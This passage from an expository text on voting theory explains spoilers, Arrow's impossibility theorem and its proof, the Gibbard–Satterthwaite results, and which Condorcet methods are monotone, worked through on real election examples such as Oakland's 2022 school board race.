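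The word "irrelevant" is confusing because it has two senses. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, separates them using the American presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore because Lincoln wasn't running. Ralph Nader was on the ballot, so he was a relevant alternative in the ordinary sense. Arrow's independence condition excludes voters' opinions of both Lincoln and Nader from the comparison of Bush and Gore.

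The removal test also assumes that voters' preferences among the remaining candidates stay the same, which may not be true when a candidate really withdraws. Blin adapts an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant plays it safe and prefers steak to spaghetti. The diner then hears that the restaurant also serves lobster, takes this as a sign of quality, and now prefers spaghetti. A candidate's entry might likewise change what voters think of the others, and ballots from a single election can't show whether it did.

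### Why no majority method can abolish spoilers

An electorate can behave like the pie customer even when every voter has a consistent ranking and keeps to it. Take any method that always names one winner and elects the majority's choice when there are two candidates. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Winner | Loser to remove | New winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C, who beats A |
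| B | C | A, who beats B |
| C | A | B, who beats C |

Whichever candidate the method elects, removing the candidate the winner beats makes the third candidate win, so the removed candidate is a spoiler. The proof does not depend on how the method chooses among three candidates, so it applies to IRV, plurality, the Borda count and every Condorcet method.

The conflict remains when a method can name several winners. Holliday and Pacuit prove this using the requirement that a winner still wins after other candidates are removed. In a three-way cycle, every winner, tied or not, loses head-to-head to one rival, and would lose to that rival if the third candidate left.

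The argument extends to larger fields. Suppose a method elects W, but a majority prefers X to W. If we remove the other candidates one at a time until only W and X are left, X wins, so the winner must have changed at some step. W therefore keeps winning whichever other candidates are removed only if W beats every rival, which makes W the Condorcet winner. This is essentially a theorem in Grofman's *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, which uses Arrow's name for removal independence. With many candidates, the result may change only after several losers are removed, so there may be no single spoiler in the full field.

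One way to satisfy removal independence is to give up majority rule between two candidates. Darlington writes that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki created majority judgment specifically to satisfy removal independence. Voters grade each candidate, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If a candidate drops out and voters keep the same grades for the others, the others' medians stay the same. But suppose that three voters give A grades of 5, 2 and 1 out of 5 and, in the same order, give B grades of 4, 1 and 5. B wins with a median of 4 to A's 2, although two of the three voters prefer A.

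Holliday and Pacuit doubt that a method should prevent every such effect. In their example, every candidate in a cycle loses to another, but c's loss is the narrowest, so they think c should win, even though a would beat c if b had not run. They want a method to block only those spoilers who lose head to head to the candidate they harm. On this reasoning, Arab had the best claim to the 2021 Minneapolis council seat, because Arab's 19-vote loss to Worlobah was the narrowest in that cycle.

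They defend breaking Arrow's independence on similar grounds. They argue that a majority of a given size can be enough for a defeat in one election but not in another where the majorities form a cycle, just as whether a person counts as tall depends partly on who else is in the comparison. This is a reasonable defense for cycles, where the majorities contradict one another, but it doesn't justify R's effect on the 100-voter election, which has no cycle.

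### What still separates the methods

When there is a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet method has no spoilers. Removing a loser leaves the Condorcet winner ahead of everyone who remains, so the method elects the same candidate again. On the 100-voter profile, the three kinds of method give these results:

| Method | Winner | Without L | Without C | Without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | R | C | L | – |
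| IRV | L | – | L | C |
| Any Condorcet method | C | C | – | C |

Among methods that follow the majority between two candidates, only Condorcet methods guarantee that removing losing candidates never changes the result when there is a Condorcet winner. If a method elects W when C is the Condorcet winner, removing everyone else makes C win. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019) reach the same conclusion in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* by extending a theorem from Kenneth May. May proved in 1952 that with two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and lets any gain in support break a tie. Horan and colleagues add removal independence to these conditions and show that, in larger fields with a Condorcet winner, the only rule that satisfies them all is to elect that winner.

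IRV can have a spoiler even when it elects the Condorcet winner. For example, a fourth candidate, D, could join the 100-voter profile so that 34 voters rank the candidates L, C, R, D; 29 rank them C, L, R, D; 18 rank them R, C, D, L; and 19 rank them D, R, C, L. Because D splits R's support, IRV eliminates R first, which raises C to 47 votes. It then eliminates D, and C beats L by 66 to 34. If D withdraws, R inherits D's 19 first preferences, and the ballots are those of the original profile, in which IRV eliminates C first and L wins.

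Condorcet methods have a similar but weaker guarantee for Arrow's independence. If X is the Condorcet winner in one profile and Y in another, some voters must have changed how they rank X against Y. A Condorcet method therefore can't replace X with Y merely because voters have moved a third candidate, as long as both profiles have a Condorcet winner. The guarantee fails when there is a cycle. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A beats both rivals by two votes to one. If the second voter moves C above A, the ballots form Condorcet's three-voter cycle, and a method that treats voters and candidates alike must declare a three-way tie. A no longer finishes ahead of B, although no voter has changed how they rank the two. Arrow's theorem is much more general, since it doesn't assume majority rule.

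Under a Condorcet method, a new candidate can keep someone who would otherwise be the Condorcet winner from winning only by beating that person head to head. Palin in Alaska and Wright in Burlington each lost head to head to the Condorcet winner, so neither could have been a spoiler under any Condorcet method.

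## Arrow's theorem and what it implies for comparing methods

IRV, plurality, the Borda count and every Condorcet method violate independence of irrelevant alternatives for some sets of ballots. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, any method that ranks all the candidates from voters' ballots can satisfy this condition only by violating another that seems even more basic.

### The theorem

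Fix a finite number of voters and at least three candidates. A ranking rule takes a profile and returns a collective ranking of the candidates, possibly with ties. The collective ranking must be complete and transitive, just as each voter's ranking is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Arrow's conditions in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted ballots: the rule returns a ranking for every possible profile. Three voters and three candidates already allow 216 profiles, or 2,197 if ballots may contain ties.
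- Unanimity: if every voter ranks X above Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- Arrow's independence: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank X against Y.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose preference for X over Y always puts X above Y, whatever the other voters want.

By Arrow's theorem, no ranking rule meets all four conditions. Each condition is mild on its own. A rule could meet any one of them and still give some voters more weight than others, overrule the majority in a two-way race or penalize a candidate for gaining support.

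With two candidates, majority rule meets all four. With three or more, giving up any one requirement makes the rest possible:

- Copying the first voter's ballot breaks only the ban on dictators.
- The Borda count breaks only Arrow's independence.
- Returning the candidates in alphabetical order, whatever the ballots, breaks only unanimity.
- Majority rule works for an odd number of voters if their preferences are always single-peaked.
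- Pairwise majority rule, which puts X above Y when more voters prefer X to Y, meets all four conditions but does not always return a transitive ranking.

Dropping unanimity from Arrow's conditions allows very few additional rules. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) restates a result by Robert Wilson, who replaced unanimity with a much weaker condition. For any two candidates, the rule must rank the first at least as high as the second on some profile. The only rules that satisfy this and Arrow's other conditions either declare every candidate tied on every profile or follow one voter's ballot or its reverse.

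Pairwise majority rule fails because it can produce majority cycles. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove that every non-transitive rule that meets the four conditions also produces a cycle for some profile. This cycle runs through all the candidates, so nobody comes first or last.

The word "dictator" can mislead because Arrow's definition concerns agreement with the outcome, not power over it. The Stanford entry describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him, so he is always on the winning side and counts as a dictator, though he controls nothing. Allowing unrestricted ballots rules out this case, because a dictator must then prevail even when everybody else disagrees with him.

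### Proof by decisive groups

The proof shows that if a ranking rule meets the first three conditions, there are smaller and smaller groups of voters who always get their way, until only one voter is left.

A group carries X over Y if X finishes above Y when everyone in the group ranks X above Y and everyone else ranks Y above X. By Arrow's independence, the positions of other candidates make no difference, so one profile with this division of opinion is enough to show that the group carries X over Y. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members rank any candidate above any other, the collective ranking does the same, however everyone else votes.

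A group that carries a single pair is decisive. To see why, let group G carry X over Y, and let Z be a third candidate. Take any profile in which every member of G ranks X above Z, while the other voters rank X and Z as they please. Now move Y, and nobody else, to these positions:

| Voters | Order after moving Y |
|---|---|
| Group G | X, Y, Z |
| Everyone else | Y, then X and Z in their old order |

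Once Y has been moved, G ranks X above Y and everyone else ranks Y above X, so X finishes above Y by the starting assumption. Every voter ranks Y above Z, so Y finishes above Z by unanimity, and X finishes above Z by transitivity. Moving Y changed nobody's ranking of X against Z, so by Arrow's independence condition X also finished above Z on the original ballots. X therefore finishes above Z whenever G ranks it there, even though the starting assumption concerned only X and Y.

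A similar argument replaces the upper candidate. Suppose every member of G ranks Z above Y. Move X so that G's members rank Z above X and X above Y, and everyone else ranks X below both Y and Z. Z then finishes above X by unanimity, and X finishes above Y because G carries X over Y, so Z finishes above Y.

By repeating these moves, G can reach any pair. For example, it can go from X over Y to X over Z, then to Y over Z, and then to the reverse pair, Y over X.

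A decisive group of two or more voters always contains a smaller decisive group. Split such a group into two parts, G1 and G2, with at least one voter in each, and consider these ballots:

| Voters | Order |
|---|---|
| G1 | X, Y, Z |
| G2 | Y, Z, X |
| Everyone else | Z, X, Y |

This is Condorcet's three-voter cycle, with groups in place of the single voters. G1 and G2 together are decisive and both rank Y above Z, so Y finishes above Z. That leaves two possibilities for X:

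- If X finishes above Z, then G1 has carried X over Z, because everyone outside G1 ranks Z above X. G1 is therefore decisive.
- If X finishes level with Z or below it, then Y finishes above X, because Y is above Z. Only G2 ranks Y above X, so G2 has carried Y over X and is decisive.

The whole electorate is decisive by unanimity. If it is split in two, one part is decisive, and that part can be split again in the same way. Each split leaves a smaller decisive group, so with 100 voters it takes at most 99 splits to reach a single voter. That voter's preference decides every pair, which makes them a dictator.

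*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls these two steps field expansion and group contraction. The cycle enters in the contraction step and shows how majority rule avoids producing a dictator. Under majority rule with three voters, any two of them are decisive. Let voters 1 and 2 be the group, and use Condorcet's ballots, where voter 1 ranks A, B, C; voter 2 ranks B, C, A; and voter 3 ranks C, A, B. B beats C, and A does not beat C, so a transitive ranking would have to put B above A. But voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so the argument fails and neither voter 1 nor voter 2 becomes decisive.

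*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) contains a related proof, which relies on the fact that the overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive. Majorities lack this property. Among three voters, voters 1 and 2 form a majority, and so do voters 2 and 3, but voter 2 alone does not.

### Whether a collective ranking must be transitive

Majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, so a natural response is to drop that condition. Arrow defended transitivity by arguing that a collective choice should not depend on the path taken to it. Suppose a committee has Condorcet's preferences, so that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If it compares A with B and B with C, and then compares the two winners, it chooses A. If it starts with A against C and B against C instead, it chooses B.

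The economist Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a weaker condition prevents this. Strict preferences must be transitive, but ties need not be, so A might tie with B, and B with C, while A finishes above C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had already found that this relaxation helps little, because the only rules it adds are oligarchies, in which some group prevails whenever its members all agree and each member can block any result they oppose. An oligarchy can include the whole electorate, which treats voters equally, but X then finishes above Y only if every voter prefers X. All three candidates would tie on the 100-voter profile.

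### From rankings to a single winner

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that rank all the candidates, but an election for one seat needs only a winner. The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem of 1977 gives a similar result for methods that always name exactly one winner. Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, states it with two conditions. A candidate whom every voter ranks first must win, and the method must satisfy what he calls monotonicity, which is much stronger than the monotonicity condition that IRV fails. With three or more candidates, the only methods that meet both conditions always elect one particular voter's favourite.

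Strong monotonicity requires a winning candidate A to keep winning after voters change their ballots in any way, as long as no voter moves a candidate from below A to above A. Ordinary monotonicity covers only the case in which A moves up and the other candidates keep their order. The strong version also lets voters reorder the candidates above A, and those below A.

The 100-voter profile shows how demanding strong monotonicity is. If five voters move C above R, the IRV winner changes from L to C. Those voters rank L last both before and after the change, so strong monotonicity requires L to keep winning. Plurality also violates strong monotonicity, since C's supporters can make R lose by moving L above C. But plurality satisfies ordinary monotonicity, because a candidate who moves up can only gain first preferences.

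Strong monotonicity implies a form of Arrow's independence condition. Suppose that A wins in one profile and B wins in another, and that every voter ranks A against B the same way in both. In both profiles, we can move A and B into the top two places on every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and list the other candidates alphabetically below. No candidate passes A in the first profile or B in the second, so A still wins the first and B still wins the second. But the two profiles are now identical, so they must have the same winner, which is a contradiction. Under strong monotonicity, then, a method can change the winner from A to B only if some voter changes how they rank A against B.

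No Condorcet method that always names one winner can meet this condition, as Condorcet's three-voter example shows. Suppose the method picks A from the cycle. If voter 2 then changes their ranking from B > C > A to C > B > A, C beats both rivals by two votes to one and must win. A loses even though its position hasn't changed on any ballot. The same happens if the method picks B or C, because the voter who ranks that winner last can make another candidate the Condorcet winner by swapping the other two.

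Reny proves the theorem by finding the voter whose changed ballot changes the winner. With three candidates, the proof starts with everyone ranking A, C, B, and A wins. Voters then move B to first place one at a time, giving B, A, C. Once all have done so, B is everyone's first choice and must win. C cannot win along the way, because C is last on every changed ballot and so would still win if those ballots were changed back, but A won at the start. The winner must therefore switch from A to B when some voter, called N here, changes their ballot. The table shows the ballots just before and after the switch, followed by four further profiles.

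| Profile | Voters before N | N | Voters after N | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

Strong monotonicity settles each new profile:

- In profile 3, B is first or last on the same ballots as in profile 2, so B still wins.
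- In profile 4, only N's order of A and B has changed, so C cannot have become the winner. If B won, B would also win profile 1, where B has the same position on every ballot. A therefore wins.
- In profile 5, A has the same position on every ballot as in profile 4.
- In profile 6, the voters after N have moved A below B. C cannot win, because C would then have won profile 5. If B won, B would keep winning after N moved C to first place, since C is already above B on every ballot. But C would then be everyone's favourite. A therefore wins.

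In profile 6, N ranks A first and everybody else ranks A last. However the others change their ballots, no candidate moves from below A to above A on any ballot, so A wins whenever N ranks A first. Some voter has the same power for B, and some voter for C. These voters must all be N, since otherwise two voters could rank different candidates first and both candidates would have to win. Reny's version covers any number of candidates and appears beside an almost identical proof of Arrow's theorem.

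The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard published in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, extends the result to tactical voting. It covers methods that always name one winner and under which each of three or more candidates can win. Unless one voter is a dictator, there is a profile on which some voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. Reny derives this by showing that a method without such opportunities must be strongly monotonic. Suppose that A wins, and that one voter then changes their ballot without moving anyone from below A to above A, so that B wins. If the old ballot ranked B above A, the voter gained by changing it. If the old ballot ranked A above B, so does the new one, and a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. Like Arrow's theorem, this theorem concerns what can happen on some profile and does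 not measure how often voters could find and use such an opportunity.

### What follows for IRV and Condorcet methods

Violating Arrow's independence condition is not enough reason to replace IRV with another ranked method. The replacement would violate it too, unless it had a dictator or could rank one candidate above another whom every voter preferred. But the theorem does not answer every criticism of IRV, because it does not make the method's other failures unavoidable. For example, IRV eliminated Begich in Alaska although he beat both rivals head to head.

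Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give an example in which three methods that all violate Arrow's independence condition elect three different candidates. One voter ranks A, C, B, D; one ranks A, C, D, B; four rank C, A, B, D; and five rank B, D, A, C. A is the Condorcet winner, B has the highest Borda score, and C wins under IRV. Arrow's theorem gives no reason to prefer any of the three. An argument for A needs another basis, such as the majorities of six, seven and six of the 11 voters who prefer A to B, C and D respectively.

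Arrow's theorem does not imply that all ranked methods are equally bad, because they can violate its conditions at different rates and in different circumstances. A method that violates a condition once in a million elections fails it, just as one that violates it every week does. Arrow remarked that he had proved only that every system can work badly at times. Under a Condorcet method, unlike under IRV, moving candidate C on the ballots can change the winner from A to B only if there is no Condorcet winner in at least one of the two profiles, before or after the move.

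Flanigan and Volić also question whether a method has to cope with every conceivable profile, since the positions of real candidates and voters make many profiles unrealistic. They survey studies of roughly 3,000 real elections, in which IRV and Condorcet methods nearly always chose the same winner and plurality performed worst. Methods that all fail Arrow's conditions can therefore perform very differently, though candidates and voters might have behaved differently under a Condorcet method. Another line of research starts from the worst possible profile and adds a little random noise to the ballots to see which violations survive. Researchers have also applied this approach to Arrow's theorem.

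The theorem also does not show that Condorcet consistency and monotonicity conflict, since neither is among its conditions. Some of the confusion may come from Arrow's first version, published in 1950. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) notes that this version included "positive association", a condition much like monotonicity. Arrow later replaced it with unanimity, which was all the proof needed in its place.

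A voting method can be both Condorcet consistent and monotone. A simple example, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* calls the Condorcet rule, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares all the candidates tied. If the Condorcet winner moves up on some ballots, that candidate still beats everyone. If all the candidates are tied and X moves up, X may become the Condorcet winner, but nobody else can, because no other candidate has gained a vote against anyone. X therefore never stops winning by gaining support. However, the rule can't fill a single seat when there is a cycle.

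In 1982 the political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. The theorem supports this only if a coherent popular will has to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, and critics most often reject independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the 100-voter profile, the majority preference for C over L is a fact about the electorate, whether or not some other profile would produce a cycle.

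Unlike Arrow, some theorists look for a list of conditions that only one method can meet. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, does this for a Condorcet method intended for elections with four or five finalists. He accepts that such a proof cannot settle which method to use, since other methods have their own lists. The proof identifies conditions that a method meets, but people still have to decide how much each one matters.

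### Rated ballots

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, and a rated ballot contains more information than a ranking. A voter who grades A "good" and B "acceptable" has the same ranking as one who grades A "good" and B "terrible". With an odd number of voters, ordering the candidates by median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, if independence is restated so that the order of X and Y depends only on the grades voters give them. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover rated ballots.

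This independence is weaker than Arrow's. Suppose three voters grade A at 3, 3 and 1 out of 5 and, in the same order, grade B at 2, 2 and 5. A leads with a median of 3 to B's 2. If the first voter raises A to 5 and B to 4, B leads by 4 to 3, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer. A third candidate can also change the result between A and B if voters grade on a curve, for instance by always giving the top grade to their favourite among those running.

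Grades must also mean roughly the same thing to different people. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a set of grades contains no more information than the rankings behind it, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies. The economist Amartya Sen found something similar in 1970 for numerical measures of how strongly people prefer one option to another, which remove the impossibility only if they are comparable between people. Even where voters share a scale, the candidate with the highest median grade can lose a two-way majority vote, as in the earlier example of majority judgment, so median grades do not help a city that wants to elect Condorcet winners.

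## Condorcet methods that are monotone

A rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise declares all the candidates tied, is both Condorcet consistent and monotone. An election for one seat also needs a winner when the majorities form a cycle, and several methods choose one while still meeting both criteria.

Black's method, which Duncan Black proposed in 1958, is the easiest to check for monotonicity. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Suppose X wins and some voters then move X up. If X was the Condorcet winner, X still is. If there was no Condorcet winner, moving X up cannot make anyone else one, so either X becomes the Condorcet winner or the Borda count still decides. In that case X still wins, because X has gained points and the candidates X passed have lost some.

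The same argument works with any monotone method in place of the Borda count. Condorcet consistency and monotonicity are therefore compatible.

*Total Vote Runoff* (Foley, 2023) illustrates Black's method with a cycle in which A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Adding up each candidate's votes from both contests gives A 85, B 120 and C 95, so B wins.

Black's method elects the candidate who wins every pairwise contest. If a cycle leaves no such candidate, it elects the one with the most total votes across all pairwise contests. When there is a cycle, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle use the size of each majority to decide which majorities to override.

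### Minimax

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss has the smallest margin. A candidate with no losses has a worst loss of zero.

A Condorcet winner has no pairwise losses, and every other candidate loses at least to the Condorcet winner. Minimax therefore elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

Minimax is also monotone. If X moves up on some ballots and nothing else changes, every rival's margin over X shrinks or stays the same, so X's worst loss can't grow. The rivals' contests with one another don't change, and their losses to X can't shrink, so no rival's worst loss can shrink. If X had the smallest worst loss before, X still has it.

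The November 2022 race for the District 4 seat on Oakland's school board shows how minimax handles a cycle. An error in the count first made Nick Resnick the winner. The corrected IRV count eliminated Pecolia Manigo, who had the fewest first preferences, and elected Mike Hutchinson over Resnick by 256 votes. The ballot records in *BallotRank* put that margin at 299 and show that there was no Condorcet winner:

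| Contest | Margin |
|---|---|
| Resnick beats Manigo | 557 |
| Hutchinson beats Resnick | 299 |
| Manigo beats Hutchinson | 46 |

Each candidate lost once. Hutchinson's loss was by 46 votes, Resnick's by 299 and Manigo's by 557, so minimax elects Hutchinson.

### Ranked pairs

The economist Nicolaus Tideman published ranked pairs in 1987. It builds a ranking from the largest majorities down:

1. List the head-to-head wins in order of margin, largest first.
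2. Go down the list and lock in each win, unless it would complete a cycle with wins already locked in. Skip any win that would.
3. Elect the candidate who has no locked-in loss.

In Oakland, the method locks in Resnick's win over Manigo and then Hutchinson's win over Resnick. Manigo's win over Hutchinson would complete the cycle, so the method skips it, and Hutchinson wins.

### Schulze's beat-path method

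Markus Schulze's method also counts indirect wins. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a path from A to C, even if C beats A directly. A path's strength is the smallest margin along it, and a missing path has strength zero. A candidate wins if their strongest path to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest path back.

These are the strongest paths in Oakland:

| Pair | Strongest path from the first | Strongest path back |
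|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and Resnick | 299, direct | 46, through Manigo |
| Hutchinson and Manigo | 299, through Resnick | 46, direct |
| Resnick and Manigo | 557, direct | 46, through Hutchinson |

Hutchinson wins because the path from Hutchinson to each rival is stronger than the path back. Manigo beats Hutchinson directly, but by a smaller margin than either one on the path from Hutchinson through Resnick to Manigo.

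### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit designed Split Cycle, which has two steps:

1. In every cycle, find the win with the smallest margin.
2. After checking all the cycles, discard those wins. Each win that remains counts as a defeat, and the winner is the candidate with no defeats.

The remaining defeats can't form a cycle, because step 2 would have discarded at least one of them. Some candidate is therefore always undefeated. If more than one is, the election needs a tie-breaker.

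Oakland has one cycle, and Manigo's 46-vote win is the smallest in it. Without that win, Hutchinson is undefeated.

All four methods agree whenever three candidates form a cycle with unequal margins. Each sets aside or outweighs the smallest majority, so the candidate who lost by that majority wins. Holliday credits Condorcet with this rule for three candidates.

### Why the other three are also monotone

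Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle all elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. No other candidate beats the Condorcet winner, so there is no loss to lock in under ranked pairs, no path of wins leading back to that candidate under Schulze's method, and no cycle that could cancel one of the candidate's wins under Split Cycle.

As with minimax, the proofs of monotonicity start from the fact that when X moves up, X's wins grow or stay the same, X's losses shrink or stay the same, and the margins between other candidates don't change.

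Schulze's method is monotone. Suppose some voters raise X on their ballots without reordering the other candidates. A path from X to Y starts with one of X's wins and doesn't return to X, so none of its margins can shrink and the path can't get weaker. A path from Y to X ends with one of X's losses, so it can't get stronger. If X's strongest path to each other candidate was at least as strong as the strongest path back, it still is, so X still wins.

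Split Cycle can be proved monotone in a similar way. Holliday and Pacuit show that Y defeats X exactly when Y's margin over X is larger than the strength of the strongest path from X back to Y. Raising X on a ballot cannot increase that margin or weaken that path, so an undefeated X stays undefeated.

To prove that ranked pairs is monotone, assume that all the margins are different and suppose X wins. Then the method has skipped every win over X, so no chain of locked-in wins leads to X. X's own wins therefore never complete a cycle, and the method locks in all of them. When X moves up, X's wins come earlier in the list and X's losses come later.

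If a rival Y beats X, the method skipped Y's win because a chain of larger wins already led from X to Y. After the change, that chain is still in place when the method reaches Y's win, so the method skips that win again. Wins between other candidates stay locked in or skipped as before, because a cycle through X would need a locked-in win over X, and there isn't one.

These proofs concern the form of monotonicity in which voters move a candidate up on existing ballots. Woodall's *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* describes nine forms and shows that Condorcet consistency is incompatible with many of them. Some of these conflicts arise when new voters join the election.

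### A Condorcet loser who wins under minimax

The four methods can disagree when there are four candidates. Here is a profile with 69 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | A | B | C | D |
| 13 | B | C | A | D |
| 10 | D | B | C | A |
| 22 | D | C | A | B |
| 1 | B | C | D | A |
| 1 | C | D | A | B |

A beats B by 21 votes, B beats C by 23 and C beats A by 25. D loses to A by 1, to B by 3 and to C by 5, which makes D the Condorcet loser. More than half of the voters, 35 of the 69, rank D last.

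| Candidate | Wins | Losses | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B by 21, D by 1 | C by 25 | 25 |
| B | C by 23, D by 3 | A by 21 | 21 |
| C | A by 25, D by 5 | B by 23 | 23 |
| D | – | A by 1, B by 3, C by 5 | 5 |

Minimax elects D. It considers only a candidate's worst loss, so three narrow losses count for no more than one.

The other three methods elect B:

- **Ranked pairs** locks in C over A and B over C, skips A over B, and then locks in all three wins over D. The resulting order is B, C, A, D.
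- **Schulze's method** finds a path of strength 23 from B to A and another from B to C, against 21 in the opposite direction each time. No path leads from D to anyone.
- **Split Cycle** discards A's win over B as the smallest in the cycle. D isn't in any cycle, so even A's one-vote win counts as a defeat.

IRV elects neither B nor D. C and then B go out, and A beats D by 35 to 34.

*Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) describes Smith consistency, which rules out such results. A method is Smith consistent if its winner always comes from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. Here the Smith set is A, B and C. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle are Smith consistent, but minimax isn't. Choosing the minimax winner from the Smith set alone would fix this and elect B. Minimax also lacks independence of clones, which the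 other three methods have, though ranked pairs requires careful handling of ties.

Holliday proposes a simpler method for Alaska-style general elections with four finalists. It elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties in favour of the candidate with the smallest loss. In the 69-voter profile, A, B and C have two wins each, and B wins again because its loss is the smallest.

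This method is also monotone if no head-to-head contest is tied. When the winner X moves up on some ballots, X can't lose any wins and no rival can gain any. A rival who still ties with X on wins must have the same wins as before, so neither that rival's losses nor X's advantage in the tie-break has shrunk.

### Where ranked pairs and Schulze's method differ

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method can also elect different candidates. The mathematician Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that any set of margins can come from real ballots as long as the margins are all odd or all even, with zero counting as even. It is therefore enough to choose the margins:

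| Win | Margin |
|---|---|
| D over A | 11 |
| A over C | 9 |
| B over C | 7 |
| C over D | 5 |
| A over B | 3 |
| B over D | 1 |

Ranked pairs locks in the three largest wins and skips C over D, which would complete a cycle with D over A and A over C. It then locks in A over B and skips B over D. D wins because it has no locked-in loss.

Under Schulze's method, B has a path to D through C with a strength of 5, while D's path to B through A has a strength of 3. B also has the stronger path against A, by 5 to 3, and against C, by 7 to 3, so B wins.

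Minimax also elects B, whose only loss is by 3. Split Cycle discards the wins of C over D, A over B and B over D, which leaves B and D undefeated. Holliday and Pacuit prove that the winners under ranked pairs and Schulze's method are always among the Split Cycle winners.

Holliday and Pacuit prefer Split Cycle partly because under it a candidate can eliminate another only by beating them head to head. Under ranked pairs in this example, D finishes ahead of B although B beat D. They think such a result would be hard to explain to the losing side. However, Split Cycle needs a tie-breaker more often. In their simulations of very large electorates, it left an average of 1.01 winners with four candidates and 1.16 with ten.

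These differences seem to matter little in practice. *BallotRank* compared minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method on 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner, two American and 14 Scottish. It reports that the three methods always agreed, apart from ties.

However, at least one entry in that comparison looks wrong. It lists Worlobah as the winner of the 2021 Minneapolis council race under all three methods. By the study's own margins, Arab had the smallest loss in the cycle, at 15 votes (19 in Graham-Squire and McCune's count), so all three methods should elect Arab.

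### Condorcet methods that fail monotonicity

Some Condorcet methods can make a winner lose by gaining support, though only when there is no Condorcet winner at the start.

Baldwin's method is the best-known case. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the remaining candidates' scores. Electowiki's *Baldwin's method* traces the systematic version to Joseph Baldwin in 1926. After Alaska's August 2022 election, Foley and the economist Eric Maskin proposed it for American elections as Total Vote Runoff. Foley presents it as IRV, except that each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest total votes across the head-to-head contests, who is also the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

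In the Alaska election, Begich has 189,076 total votes, Peltola has 170,717 and Palin has 149,644. Palin goes out first, and Begich beats Peltola.

With complete ballots, a candidate's Borda score equals the average score plus half the sum of that candidate's pairwise margins. The candidate with the lowest sum is eliminated. These sums add up to zero across all candidates, and a Condorcet winner's margins are all positive, so a Condorcet winner never has the lowest sum.

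Oakland's cycle shows how Baldwin's method can fail monotonicity. With losses counted as negative, the margins add up to 258 for Resnick, 253 for Hutchinson and −511 for Manigo. Baldwin's method eliminates Manigo, and Hutchinson then beats Resnick. Black's method, scored the same way, would elect Resnick.

Now suppose 385 voters who ranked Resnick directly above Hutchinson swap the two. Each swap adds 2 to Hutchinson's margin over Resnick:

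| | Hutchinson | Resnick | Manigo | Eliminated | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 253 | 258 | −511 | Manigo | Hutchinson |
| After 385 swaps | 1,023 | −512 | −511 | Resnick | Manigo |

Resnick falls one point below Manigo and is eliminated. Manigo then beats Hutchinson by the same 46 votes as before. The added support therefore makes Hutchinson lose, and any larger number of swaps has the same effect. Under minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's method or Split Cycle, Hutchinson would still win, because the 46-vote loss is still the smallest in the cycle.

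The cause is the same as in IRV. Hutchinson can beat Resnick but not Manigo, and the extra support causes Resnick to be eliminated. pref-voting's *Violation of Monotonicity* gives an example in which Baldwin's method fails monotonicity with only five voters, although the example starts from a three-way tie.

Raynaud's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the largest head-to-head loss, isn't monotone either. It elects Hutchinson on the original Oakland margins. After 130 swaps from Resnick to Hutchinson, Resnick's loss to Hutchinson grows to 559, two more than Manigo's loss to Resnick, so Resnick is eliminated and Manigo wins.

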